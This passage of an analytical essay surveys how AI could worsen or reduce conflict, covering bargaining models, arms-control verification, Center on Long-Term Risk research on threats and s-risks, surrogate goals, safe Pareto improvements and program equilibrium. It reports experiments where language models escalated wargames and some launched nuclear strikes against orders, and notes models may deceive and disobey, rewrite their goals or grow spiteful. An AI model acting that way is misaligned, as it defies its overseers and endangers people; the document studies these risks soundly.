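The objection therefore holds for tools that one government uses privately to work out how much it can demand. It is weaker for tools that catch false alarms, correct overconfidence or give both sides the same forecast. If B also learned that A's chance was 0.85, it would concede up to 95 and a deal would be possible again, though on worse terms for B. The effect depends largely on who has the tool, what they use it for and whether they heed its forecasts. Alexander observes that it is hard to convince politicians to take forecasts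 seriously, which limits both the benefit and the harm.

### Mediation

AI mediators could help people find terms that all sides accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in the UK wrote down their opinions on political questions. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one that was likely to have broad support. It then revised the statement in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage was modest, and participants had little reason to hide what they wanted. Governments in a dispute do, because a side that reveals the least it would accept may get no more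 than that. A mediator also can't make either side keep its promises.

### Checking that a rival keeps an agreement

Even a loose limit on arms can prevent a war if both sides can check it. In the earlier example, A is rearming, and its chance of winning will rise from 0.3 this year to 0.9 next year. B attacks because war is worth 130 to it and waiting is worth at most 120. If an agreement held A's chance next year to 0.75, waiting could be worth up to 135 to B, and B would no longer have to attack, even though A would still become much stronger. But the agreement works only if B can tell whether A is heading for 0.75 or 0.9.

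*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors solved a similar problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Some researchers try to reverse-engineer what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate, and private companies develop most of it.

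Fujimoto and Benz suggest that participating states monitor the computing power used to develop military AI, with safeguards against tampering. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than they can judge what a model might do. Fujimoto and Benz would limit the monitoring to military systems to avoid burdening civilian research. They also suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military AI than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

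Limiting the scheme to military AI creates a loophole, because a state could train a model in a civilian data centre and then give it to its army. The paper describes a similar difficulty with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because most biological research has both peaceful and military uses. According to the paper, military AI will probably be even harder to verify. Any agreement among AI developers to slow down would also need a way to check what each developer was doing.

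Inspections can also reveal too much. A state that opens its model weights, code, training data and logs to a rival may expose weaknesses that the rival could exploit. Ideally, an inspection would answer the agreed question and reveal nothing else, as the neutron measurements more or less did. Fujimoto and Benz call for information-sharing agreements that protect each side's secrets, but the technical methods are unfinished. Until they are ready, states can take confidence-building measures, such as telling each other about their military AI research without agreeing to limit it.

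### Agents that are inclined to cooperate

If governments delegate decisions to AI agents, the agents' behaviour can start or prevent a conflict. Hendrycks and his co-author propose agents that help strangers, return favours and care whether others achieve their goals. They prefer this to training agents to play games better, because that training could also make AI more capable in general. They also propose reputation systems, which record how each agent has treated others.

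The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a reputation system could work. An agent that betrays a cooperative partner gets 0 instead of −1, a gain of one point. If later partners know about the betrayal and defect in return, the agent gets −2 instead of −1 in each later round, a loss of one point each time. Betrayal therefore loses points on average if, after every round, there is more than a 50% chance of another round with a partner who knows the record. The record must also stay attached to the agent, because reputation does little to deter betrayal if the owner can restart the agent under a new name.

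The 2022 paper argues that the right dispositions would also reduce the risk of collusion, because helping strangers supports cooperation in a large, open group but not a conspiracy, which needs a closed group and often secrecy.

Language models have made experiments with several agents much easier to run than in 2022, so one dot for tractability now looks too low. But the results are not encouraging. In an experiment described by Fujimoto and Benz, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of rival nations, who could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but all escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally used violence or nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues (2025) got similar results with twelve newer models. Some launched nuclear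 strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

All these models are now old, and they may have treated the simulations as games, but the experiments are still good evidence that cooperative behaviour does not come automatically with greater ability. It is also unclear who would use a cooperative agent. The 2022 paper asks what military would want AI that avoids seeking power without international coordination. A military might have the same doubts about an agent that helps strangers, since an enemy could take advantage of it.

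### Cooperative AI between adversaries

Fujimoto and Benz try to combine this research with arms control under the heading "Cooperative AI between Adversaries". They propose simulating negotiations among several parties, training AI on feedback from groups as well as individuals, and modelling which agreements competing states would have reason to keep. They also want AI systems to take part in "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share knowledge, aims and ways of testing claims. These networks would include military strategists, diplomats and civilian leaders as well as scientists.

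Much of this is already part of arms control, which starts from the idea that enemies can both gain by limiting their weapons. Scientists have long worked to reduce the role of nuclear arms, notably through the Pugwash Conferences. The new elements are large-scale simulation and the use of AI systems as participants. Simulation could help if it showed, before anyone signed a treaty, that one side would have a reason to cheat. But simulated negotiators would have to behave like real ones, and the experiments on escalation give some reason to doubt that they would.

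The case for AI participants is weaker. Fujimoto and Benz themselves warn that language models may deceive people and disobey orders. They argue that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement between two countries if both let today's models make their military decisions. They don't explain how rivals would come to trust an AI participant. For now, the proposal adds some research questions to arms control but no working method.

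The same paper reports objections to arms control. Some critics say it can make war more likely by weakening the restraining effect of the balance of power. In the bargaining model, the danger comes from sudden shifts of power, so this objection is a reason to phase in limits gradually. Other critics say arms control is futile because it leaves the conflict of interests in place, but bargains avert wars without removing that conflict.

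More practically, the paper suggests that each state insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. If an autonomous weapon attacks by mistake, its owner may be unable to explain why or guarantee that it won't happen again, and the victim may conclude that the attack was deliberate. The paper therefore recommends that states agree, before deploying these weapons, on how they would communicate after such an accident. Human control would be hard to verify, however. Inspectors could confirm that a launch system has a human operator, but not that the operator would overrule a false alarm as Petrov did.

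## The case from conflict between AI systems

Governments that keep people in charge of their weapons may still let AI systems bargain for them. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from automated trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects and talks about settling space. Clifton's 2020 agenda covers what could go wrong when the parties to such disputes have transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since written other agendas, but according to its *Research Overview*, the 2020 agenda still influences its priorities.

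### Why threats come first

The Center thinks s-risks could come about through malice, accident or conflict. It published the agenda because it considered conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected of these. It worried most about strategic threats, in which one party tries to get its way by committing to do harm if another refuses, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. The Center suspected that threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI assistance, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability, so even an unlikely event can be a large source of it if the event would be bad enough.

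An AI system that doesn't care about people might kill them for the resources they use, but it would have no particular reason to make them suffer. Threats can give it a reason. Someone who cares about suffering will give up a great deal to prevent it, so the system can gain by threatening to cause it.

In Clifton's simple model, a threatener decides whether to make a demand backed by a threat, and a target decides whether to give in. The payoffs are as follows, with the target's number first:

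| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target refuses | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener 2 worse off, so it would back down after a refusal if it still could. A target that knows this will refuse, so a threatener that expects the refusal won't make the threat. By this reasoning, rational parties who meet only once never carry out threats.

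Clifton gives three reasons why they might do so in practice. A threatener that expects many encounters may want a reputation for keeping its word. People also punish others even when it hurts them too. In one well-known experiment, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair splits, and AI systems that learn alongside other agents might pick up the same habit of punishing. Finally, the threatener may remove its own option to back down.

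For a threatener that has done this, a threat is worth 5q − 2(1 − q) if the target gives in with probability q. This is positive whenever q is above 2/7, or about 29%. Suppose 70% of targets have bound themselves to refuse in the hope of deterring threats, and the rest give in. If the threatener can't tell which targets are which, it gains 0.1 on average by making the threat, and it carries the threat out 70% of the time. Targets lose 8.5 on average.

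The worst outcome in this game is a loss of 10, but real threats could be far larger. According to the agenda, threats against what an AI system's overseer ultimately values "might be much worse" than threats against the system's resources or its ability to keep the overseer alive and comfortable. Carrying out a threat against resources can destroy no more than the target has. But if the overseer cares about suffering wherever it occurs, an attacker could threaten to create new minds that suffer, perhaps as many as its computers could run.

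### What AI would change

People have made threats and broken agreements throughout history. Clifton expects AI to change how they do so in three ways: stronger commitments, the ability of AI systems to modify themselves or build successors, and better models of other agents.

People can rarely prove that a promise is sincere, but an AI system might let others inspect its code, including a rule that binds it to keep a deal or to punish a refusal. This would help parties who want to cooperate, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that it could also make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive. AI could also make some commitments less credible. Clifton notes that AI systems lack the evolved signals, such as visible anger, that can show a person's threat is serious.

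An AI system might also rewrite its own goals or build a successor with different ones. A system that would back down when its demands are refused could replace itself with one that wouldn't. It could also build a successor that honours a treaty even when it could gain by breaking it.

Better models of other agents could reduce the harm from threats, but they wouldn't stop extortion. A threatener that could predict every target's response would threaten only those that give in, so it would never have to carry out a threat. In the example above, seven threats in ten end in harm because the threatener can't tell the targets apart. Intelligence alone may not be enough to tell them apart. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 overview of its work, the evidence about another agent often fits several models of it, especially when that agent has an incentive to hide what it knows.

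### Five causes of conflict

The same overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk lists five factors that might lead intelligent agents into conflict. Four of them can arise between AI systems that do exactly what their principals want: uncertainty about the other side, inability to commit, misread actions and incompatible commitments.

Each side may be uncertain about the other's strength or its resolve, meaning how much it would endure to win. Suppose that two states' AI systems bargain over a territory worth 100. Each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only its own system knows which. A strong state beats a weak one 80% of the time, and evenly matched states each win half the time, so a strong state expects to win 65% of the time against an opponent of unknown strength. If war costs each side 10, a strong state will accept no less than 55. A weak state's system serves its principal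 by pretending that the state is strong, so a settlement that always avoids war has to offer each side 55. That adds up to 110, and there is only 100 to divide. Clifton cites a general result by Fey and Ramsay that in disputes of this kind, a peaceful settlement exists if and only if war costs enough. In this example, it would have to cost each side at least 15.

Even an honest system may be unable to commit to an agreement. For example, a system might sincerely offer to share a mineral deposit equally for ten years, while its principal plans to replace it next year with a much more capable successor that will serve the principal just as faithfully. The system can't bind its principal, which is free to replace it. The other side, like the neighbour of a rearming state, may therefore prefer to fight now, before its rival grows stronger.

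Misread actions can turn a working agreement into a conflict. Suppose two systems police a ceasefire, and each checks once a day whether the other has broken it. If every check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there is a 45% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Clifton describes an extreme policy that responds to any violation by harming the other side as much as possible from then on. If each side can see exactly what the other does, this policy can sustain cooperation, because neither side gains by cheating. But if false alarms are possible, the first one would end the ceasefire permanently. A more forgiving policy would avoid that but let some real violations go unpunished.

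Incompatible commitments can arise from bad timing alone. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* considers a case in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. Because verifying a commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees what the other has done.

Systems designed to demand only a fair share can make the same mistake. In the original territorial dispute, war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so peace would save 20. A's developers might think it fair to split the savings equally, giving A 60. B's developers might think it fair to split the territory equally, giving B 50. Neither division leaves anyone worse off than war, but if each system has committed to its own standard, the demands add up to 110 when only 100 is available. Clifton acknowledges, in a proposal for more careful commitments, that these could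 also fail if the two agents used different rules for choosing a fair split.

The remaining cause is that an agent may have no motive to reach an agreement, or may want to harm others as an end in itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as a possible failure of alignment, although a system that faithfully served a hateful principal could be just as dangerous. The overview draws on research into why spite and aggression evolved in people. Harming others may have helped our ancestors punish unwelcome behaviour, show that they would accept losses to win, weaken less closely related rivals, or help their own group against another. Some AI training, especially among many competing agents, might create similar pressures.

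This is so far mainly an argument by analogy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions experiments on whether training AI on games in which one player's gain is another's loss makes it spiteful in other situations. The Center had not yet published the results. Even if such training produces spite, that would not show that the spite would lead to suffering on a vast scale.

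### How strong is the case?

The case for this research rests on five claims:

1. Several parties with powerful AI and partly conflicting aims will exist at the same time.
2. They will sometimes fail to reach or keep agreements, even if their AI is highly capable.
3. The losses from these failures will grow with the parties' power.
4. Some of the losses will consist of suffering on a vast scale.
5. Researchers can do something now to make the failures rarer or less harmful.

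Someone who doubts the claim about suffering can still accept the rest and conclude that the research is useful. But the case fails if a single party controls all powerful AI, or if capable parties always reach agreement.

Clifton accepts that a single dominant party looks preferable at first sight, because it would make conflict less likely, at least once it had become dominant, but Clifton also points to a long debate in international relations about which distributions of power are safest. The agenda covers people who use narrow AI tools as well as AI agents, and it has a section on human overseers, whom Clifton does not expect to bargain rationally all the time. A crisis between two governments that rely on narrow AI tools could concern supporters of either rationale, so the two rationales differ mainly in emphasis.

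There is little direct evidence of how often highly capable parties would fail to agree, and the five causes explain only how such failures could happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview says that "some very smart people disagree" that catastrophic conflict between AI systems is likely enough to worry about, and it assumes the point instead of arguing for it at length.

The effect of AI's power on expected losses from war depends on how the losses from fighting grow relative to the value at stake. If AI multiplied both by 100, the bargaining model implies that war would be just as likely and 100 times as destructive. If the losses from fighting grew faster than the value at stake, wars would be worse but rarer, which is the hope behind nuclear deterrence. Expected losses could then rise or fall.

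Threats follow a different pattern, and I find it quite plausible that the worst losses from them would grow with power. In the threat game, the threatener makes a threat whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 29%. That threshold depends only on what the threatener itself stands to gain and lose, so it would be the same if the target stood to lose 1,000 instead of 10. The larger loss would make an uncommitted target more eager to give in, but it would not affect one that had already committed to refusing.

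The claim about suffering is more speculative. A war between machines might mainly destroy equipment. For a threat to cause suffering on a vast scale, the threatener would need power over a huge number of beings that can suffer, and the target would have to care about them but refuse the demand anyway. If the victims were new minds running on computers, software would also have to be capable of suffering, and nobody knows whether it is. These conditions could all be met, but each makes the outcome less likely. The Center's ranking of threats therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst cases would be.

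The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also achieving everything else people want from AI. The overview also gives reasons for doubt. The best way to prevent catastrophic conflict may be to work on alignment or cooperation in general. If alignment has already failed, preventing conflict between the resulting systems may be harder than preventing the failure would have been. Later AI systems might also solve the problem for us, though the overview argues that alignment could fail before they do.

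The research could also backfire. Clifton warns that a better understanding of commitment might make threats more common and more effective. Research on making commitments credible is therefore safer if it favours promises over threats, but that may be difficult when the same mechanism can support both. The agenda also cites the argument that naive use of idealised models of rationality did harm in Cold War strategy.

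### What counts as an s-risk?

The Center originally defined s-risks as events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. An early reader of the agenda found the boundaries of this definition unclear. If humanity settled enough planets, and life on each were much like life on Earth today, total suffering would vastly exceed everything in Earth's past. This future would count as an s-risk, although many people would welcome it. The reader wondered how far a concern with s-risks would change the research, and whether basing the research on a particular ethical view might exclude people who could otherwise have cooperated.

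The Center changed the definition soon afterwards. An s-risk must now involve suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that people can influence. Suppose the science-fiction future, with 1,000 units of suffering, has a 99% chance of happening, and a far worse future, with 1,000,000 units, has a 1% chance. The expected amount is 10,990 units. The science-fiction future contains less than a tenth of that and the worse future about 91 times as much, so only the worse future clearly counts as an s-risk.

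This helps with the example but leaves the boundary vague, because "significant" has no exact meaning. Whether an event counts also now depends on far-future forecasts that nobody can make with much confidence. A better reply is that most of the research doesn't depend on where the boundary lies. People who disagree about the science-fiction future can still agree that an AI system should not carry out a catastrophic threat.

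### The case without s-risks

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing conflict would be valuable even to people who do not care about reducing suffering. Conflict could cause an existential catastrophe, make other catastrophes more likely, or waste resources that civilisation needs to reach its potential. The Center concedes that the research is more clearly important to people who put preventing suffering first.

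In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) focus on human extinction because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They deliberately leave out futures in which humanity survives but fares poorly. They point out that most technical work on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with one person giving tasks to one AI system.

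Suppose researchers learn to make a powerful system do what one person wants. Outsiders will then want a share of the control, and the system's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have an incentive to sell copies, and other developers will try to build their own versions. Critch and Krueger conclude that many people will soon rely on many such systems, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. The thesis supports the first claim in the argument above, although a developer far enough ahead might resist these pressures.

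In their account, humans could go extinct without any threat or wish to harm. People need breathable air, drinkable water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. If AI systems together changed the Earth in ways that nobody could stop, they would probably make it uninhabitable for people unless people had taken great care to prevent that. For example, companies run entirely by AI might trade with one another until people had nothing left to offer them. The companies' use of resources or their waste could then kill everyone, even though no single developer was responsible. Critch and Krueger note that people might survive the effects of an AI system in normal times but not after a human conflict had destroyed the resources they needed to cope.

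Critch and Krueger give historical examples on both sides of the question of whether people would coordinate in time. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. In the First World War, armies had machine guns and poison gas but no tactics suited to them, and an unprecedented number of people died. Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. They argue that researchers should work on the technical problems of many people relying on many AI systems before the world needs the solutions, but they don't predict whether people will coordinate in time.

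This claim is more modest than Clifton's, and people can accept it without any view about s-risks. But it gives less support to research on threats and bargaining. An economy of AI companies could be fatal to people even if the companies kept every agreement with one another, so helping them bargain would not remove the danger and might increase it. Critch and Krueger themselves warn that research on stable relations between people and AI systems could lead to groups of AI systems that interact very stably with one another but poorly with people.

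## Research that the AI-conflict case puts first

Researchers who worry about conflict between AI systems study how the systems would bargain, looking for ways to make failed threats harmless, commitments that agents can check by reading each other's code, and shared standards of fairness. They also study how training could make a system spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk has worked on all of these. Most of its current work falls under two agendas, one on commitments that would leave every party to a dispute at least as well off, and one on malicious motives.

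### Making failed threats harmless

A surrogate goal is a harmless goal that an agent adopts so that others aim their threats at that goal instead of at what the agent cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at the Center, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, turned the idea into a general theory. The players of a game Γ hand it to representatives, who may be people or AI systems, without knowing how the representatives will play it. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome the representatives reach, and let u give its value to each of the original players. The players can also tell the representatives to play a changed game, Γ<sup>s</sup>, with fewer options or different payoffs. The changed game is a safe Pareto improvement on the original if, for every player,

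u(Π(Γ<sup>s</sup>)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

Unlike an ordinary compromise, a safe Pareto improvement is certain to leave both sides at least as well off, whatever would have happened without it. In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver gets 1 if only the other swerves. Two drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both turn down a coin toss over who gives way, since the toss is worth 0 on average and each expects 1. Neither would have that reason to turn down a safe Pareto improvement.

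In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries claim a desert with oil under it, and each appoints a commission to decide what to do. If both send troops to take the desert, each gets a payoff of −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both keep their troops on defence, each gets 1. The countries could also disarm and send only a leader to claim the desert, but an armed rival would invade a disarmed country, so neither commission would choose this on its own.

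Now suppose both countries forbid their commissions to raise an army, and reward them as if a clash between two leaders were as bad as a war. The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But whenever both would have sent troops, two leaders now clash instead, and each country gets 1 rather than −3. The countries don't need to know how often this would happen, because they lose nothing if the commissions would never have clashed. If each commission would have sent troops a quarter of the time, the balanced strategy in this game, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

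The argument assumes that representatives never pick an option when another would serve them better whatever the other side does, and that removing such options does not change how they play. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of the payoffs. These assumptions are mild for ordinary players, but Oesterheld and Conitzer note that representatives who can bind themselves or delegate the game again may not ignore the bad options. Advanced AI systems might be able to do both.

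#### A threat against a button

Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. In Clifton's threat game, if the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. This second outcome happens when the threatener has bound itself to carry out its threat and the target has bound itself to refuse.

Suppose instead that the target had earlier put an AI system in charge of its decisions and made that system care about a button that does nothing. The system dislikes the button being pressed about as much as it dislikes the real harm, and it responds the same way to a threat of either. The threatener loses 1.9 by pressing the button, slightly less than it would lose by causing the real harm, so it does better to threaten the button. If the threatener has committed to carrying out its threat and the system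 has committed to refusing, the threatener presses the button and loses 1.9, but the target loses nothing by its original values.

The threatener also prefers the button when it doesn't know which kind of target it faces. In the earlier example, 30% of targets give in and the rest have committed to refusing. The payoffs are then as follows, with the target's number first:

| | Threat of real harm | Threat to press the button |
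|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| Target refuses, threat carried out | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 |
| Average | −8.5, 0.1 | −1.5, 0.17 |

Targets that give in still lose 5 points, and threats succeed as often as before. The button removes only the damage from failed threats, but that damage was 7 of the 8.5 points that targets lost on average.

The threatener has to lose something by pressing the button. Otherwise the threatener would lose nothing when a target refused, and would gain by threatening everyone. Even a loss of 1.9 makes these threats very slightly more attractive than threats of real harm, because the threatener gains on average if more than 27.5% of targets give in, compared with 28.6% for threats of real harm.

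#### How surrogate goals can fail

The threatener must be able to see that the system really cares about the button, or it may suspect a trick and threaten the real harm instead. Such mutual transparency is easy to assume in a formal model, but nobody can yet reliably read the goals of a large neural network.

The system must also treat the two threats equally, which is hard because a pressed button hurts no one. Suppose it gives in to only 20% of threats against the button. Each one is then worth −0.52 to the threatener on average, while a threat of real harm is still worth 0.1, so the threatener goes back to threatening real harm. If the system gives in 60% of the time, a threat against the button is worth 2.24, and people who would never have made a threat may start to. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, calls equal treatment "concession equivalence". If threateners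 doubt that the treatment is equal, the target can compensate them by making threats against the button somewhat easier to carry out.

Another danger is that parties may demand more if conflict becomes less harmful, much as insurance can make people careless. For example, an AI system might demand 60% of a disputed resource whether or not its rival takes part in a safe Pareto improvement, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the rival would not take part. The rival is no worse off for taking part, but the prospect of less harmful conflict has still raised the system's demand. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers think a workable scheme must rule this out, but the argument for that is not yet clear.

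It may therefore matter whether an agent adopts a surrogate goal before or after it sets its demands. If it adopts the goal first, it cares about the threats its demands provoke. But an agent that sets its demands first, knowing that its successor will have a surrogate goal, can be reckless because the threats will target something it does not care about.

Finally, a dispute may have several safe Pareto improvements, and each party may insist on the one that suits it best. This recreates the bargaining problem the method was meant to avoid, although the parties would be bargaining over gains and could return to their original strategies if talks failed.

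#### Adding money

Payments make safe Pareto improvements possible in more disputes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken in which each driver gets 3 if both swerve. If only one drives on, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If they crash, each loses 9.

The drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and bind themselves to let the slips decide. If both have written "dare", they both swerve instead of crashing, which is worth 6 to them together, and then pay 24 to an outsider who bought the right to this payment in advance. That leaves each driver at −9, as if they had crashed. If each driver writes "dare" one time in six, both do so one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a point. Each driver keeps half of that, a third of a point, whatever happens. Nobody crashes,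 but writing "dare" is as risky for the drivers as before, so they should play no more aggressively.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other. The theory assumes that parties can pay any amount without loss. That may suit two companies in a commercial dispute, but it poorly describes two AI systems fighting for survival.

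### Agents that can read each other's code

In the desert example, neither country can safely disarm unless it knows the other will do the same. Each needs a commitment that depends on the other's commitment. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described how computer programs could make such commitments. Oesterheld and Conitzer build on his theory, which is called program equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets −3 and the defector gets 0. Suppose each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program and then picks the move. Suppose also that both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects.

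1. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets −1.
2. If one player submits any other program, the texts no longer match, and the opponent's program defects.
3. The player who switched then gets −3 if the new program cooperates and −2 if it defects.
4. Both results are worse than −1, so neither player gains by switching.

Mutual cooperation is therefore stable even though the players meet only once and no court enforces a deal. A player cannot exploit the other's program, because submitting an exploitative program triggers defection.

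This particular program is fragile, since a rival who wrote the same rule with one extra space would fail the test. A deeper limitation is that programs can make too many outcomes stable, in general any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has an obvious outcome to aim for, but in Chicken, programs could enforce a win for either driver or a coin toss, and the drivers would still have to agree on which.

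Safe Pareto improvements are meant to help where that agreement is missing. In the desert example, each country could submit a program that tells its commission to play the harmless version of the game if the other country's program does the same, and to send troops otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such programs can make any safe Pareto improvement stable, provided that each player would have received at least the lowest payoff its opponents could force on it in the original game.

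#### Renegotiating after a clash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can renegotiate. Such a program first makes its usual demands. If these lead to conflict with another program that can renegotiate, it proposes less destructive outcomes and accepts one that both have proposed.

In DiGiovanni's example, two agents negotiate over the values of a powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when the demands clash, each tries to seize control without using the device. They still fight, but they avoid the worst outcome.

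Under certain assumptions about what players believe, the 2024 paper proves that each player prefers to use renegotiation and can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In Clifton's version of Chicken, that payoff is −1, which is what a driver gets by swerving alone. A clash would then leave each driver with at least −1 instead of −10. Renegotiation cannot guarantee a better payoff.

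The assumptions about beliefs are important. If a clash is no worse than being the only one to swerve, a driver has nothing to lose by driving on. Driving on yields 1 if the other swerves and −1 if not, while swerving yields 0 or −1 in the same cases. Each driver must therefore be confident that the safety net will not make the other more aggressive. One safeguard is to offer the net only to programs that would have made the same demands without it, but this requires checking what a program would have done in a situation that never arose.

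A rival can work this out from the code of a short program, but a neural network allows no comparable proof. An AI system might instead hand the negotiation to a simpler agent whose instructions others can audit, or adopt a surrogate goal, which a rival might find easier to check than a whole strategy. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding option, in which players make promises that others can verify afterward. All these options still need some way to leave whoever breaks a promise worse off.

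### Agreeing on what is fair

Much research on cooperation in machine learning has used games with a single obvious cooperative outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several cooperative outcomes, each of which someone could defend as fair.

The simplest example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If they go to different concerts, both get nothing. Going to Bach together gives the first player 4 and the second player 1, while going to Stravinsky gives each of them 2. Bach has the larger total payoff, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. Tossing a coin to decide gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximizes the product of their payoffs, another common standard in bargaining theory. Two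 developers could therefore give their agents different standards, even if each standard is reasonable.

The researchers trained agents with methods known to produce cooperation. One of these, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), makes each agent consider how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. The researchers first tested each agent with the partner it had trained with (self-play), and then with agents trained separately (cross-play), as agents from different developers would be.

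In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents cooperated both with their training partners and with agents from other training runs. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, they did well with their training partners, but different runs settled on different concerts. Agents from separate runs therefore often failed to coordinate, and both did worse than they would have at either concert. Testing agents only with their training partners would not reveal this problem.

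The disagreement led to punishment in a more complicated game, where two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They had to step on some coins together to collect them, and these shared coins benefited one agent more than the other. Agents trained to maximise the total benefit always went for the shared coins. Agents trained to dislike inequality expected the less favoured player to occasionally take a coin of its own. The training method included punishment for cheating, and agents sometimes mistook behaviour the other agent considered fair for cheating and punished it.

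Stastny and colleagues scored the results from 0, a failure to cooperate, to 1, the best possible result by one of the standards in use. Separately trained agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. When one of them was paired with an agent whose objective penalised inequality, the score was 0.12.

#### Bargaining about how to bargain

Their remedy was to give an agent a list of acceptable standards of fairness instead of one. The agent starts with one standard from the list. If the other agent seems to be following a different standard on the list, the first agent draws again at random. It punishes only behaviour that it cannot explain as a different view of fairness. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this "meta-bargaining" because the agents settle how to bargain before settling who gets what.

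In the coin game, replacing the rigid agent that disliked inequality with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. In Bach or Stravinsky, the two agents failed to coordinate only when they accepted no standard in common. If both agents accept the same two standards and each picks one at random, they have a 50% chance of matching on each draw and a 97% chance of matching at least once in five draws.

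But flexible agents can be exploited. Suppose the first player's agent accepts either concert and the second player's agent insists on Stravinsky. They end up at Stravinsky, where the first player gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get at Bach. This is better than nothing, but it rewards the second player for being stubborn. If both developers see this and build stubborn agents, both get nothing, as in Chicken. Stastny and colleagues argue that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent that does well against many different standards can be exploited by an agent that holds to one.

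The experiments used small neural networks in simple games, and the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly. They show how separately trained agents could fail, but they don't measure how often today's AI agents would. Modern agents can also discuss their options, so agents that don't mind which concert they attend should easily agree on one. It is less clear that discussion would help agents trained to insist on different standards. The more direct solution is for developers to agree on standards before they deploy their agents, and the Center has looked into how they could do this.

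#### A shared model of the dispute

Agents may also disagree about the facts. For such cases, the Center proposes collaborative game specification, in which agents first agree on a model of their dispute. The model covers what each side wants, who would probably win a fight, and how likely each side is to carry out a threat. The agents then apply a formal rule to it to find a settlement.

In the earlier territorial dispute, A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put A's chance at 0.5, so no split of the territory satisfied both. If they agreed to use 0.65 in a shared model, war would be worth 55 to A and 25 to B, and any split that gave A between 55 and 75 would be better for both than war. A rule that divides the savings from peace equally would give A 65.

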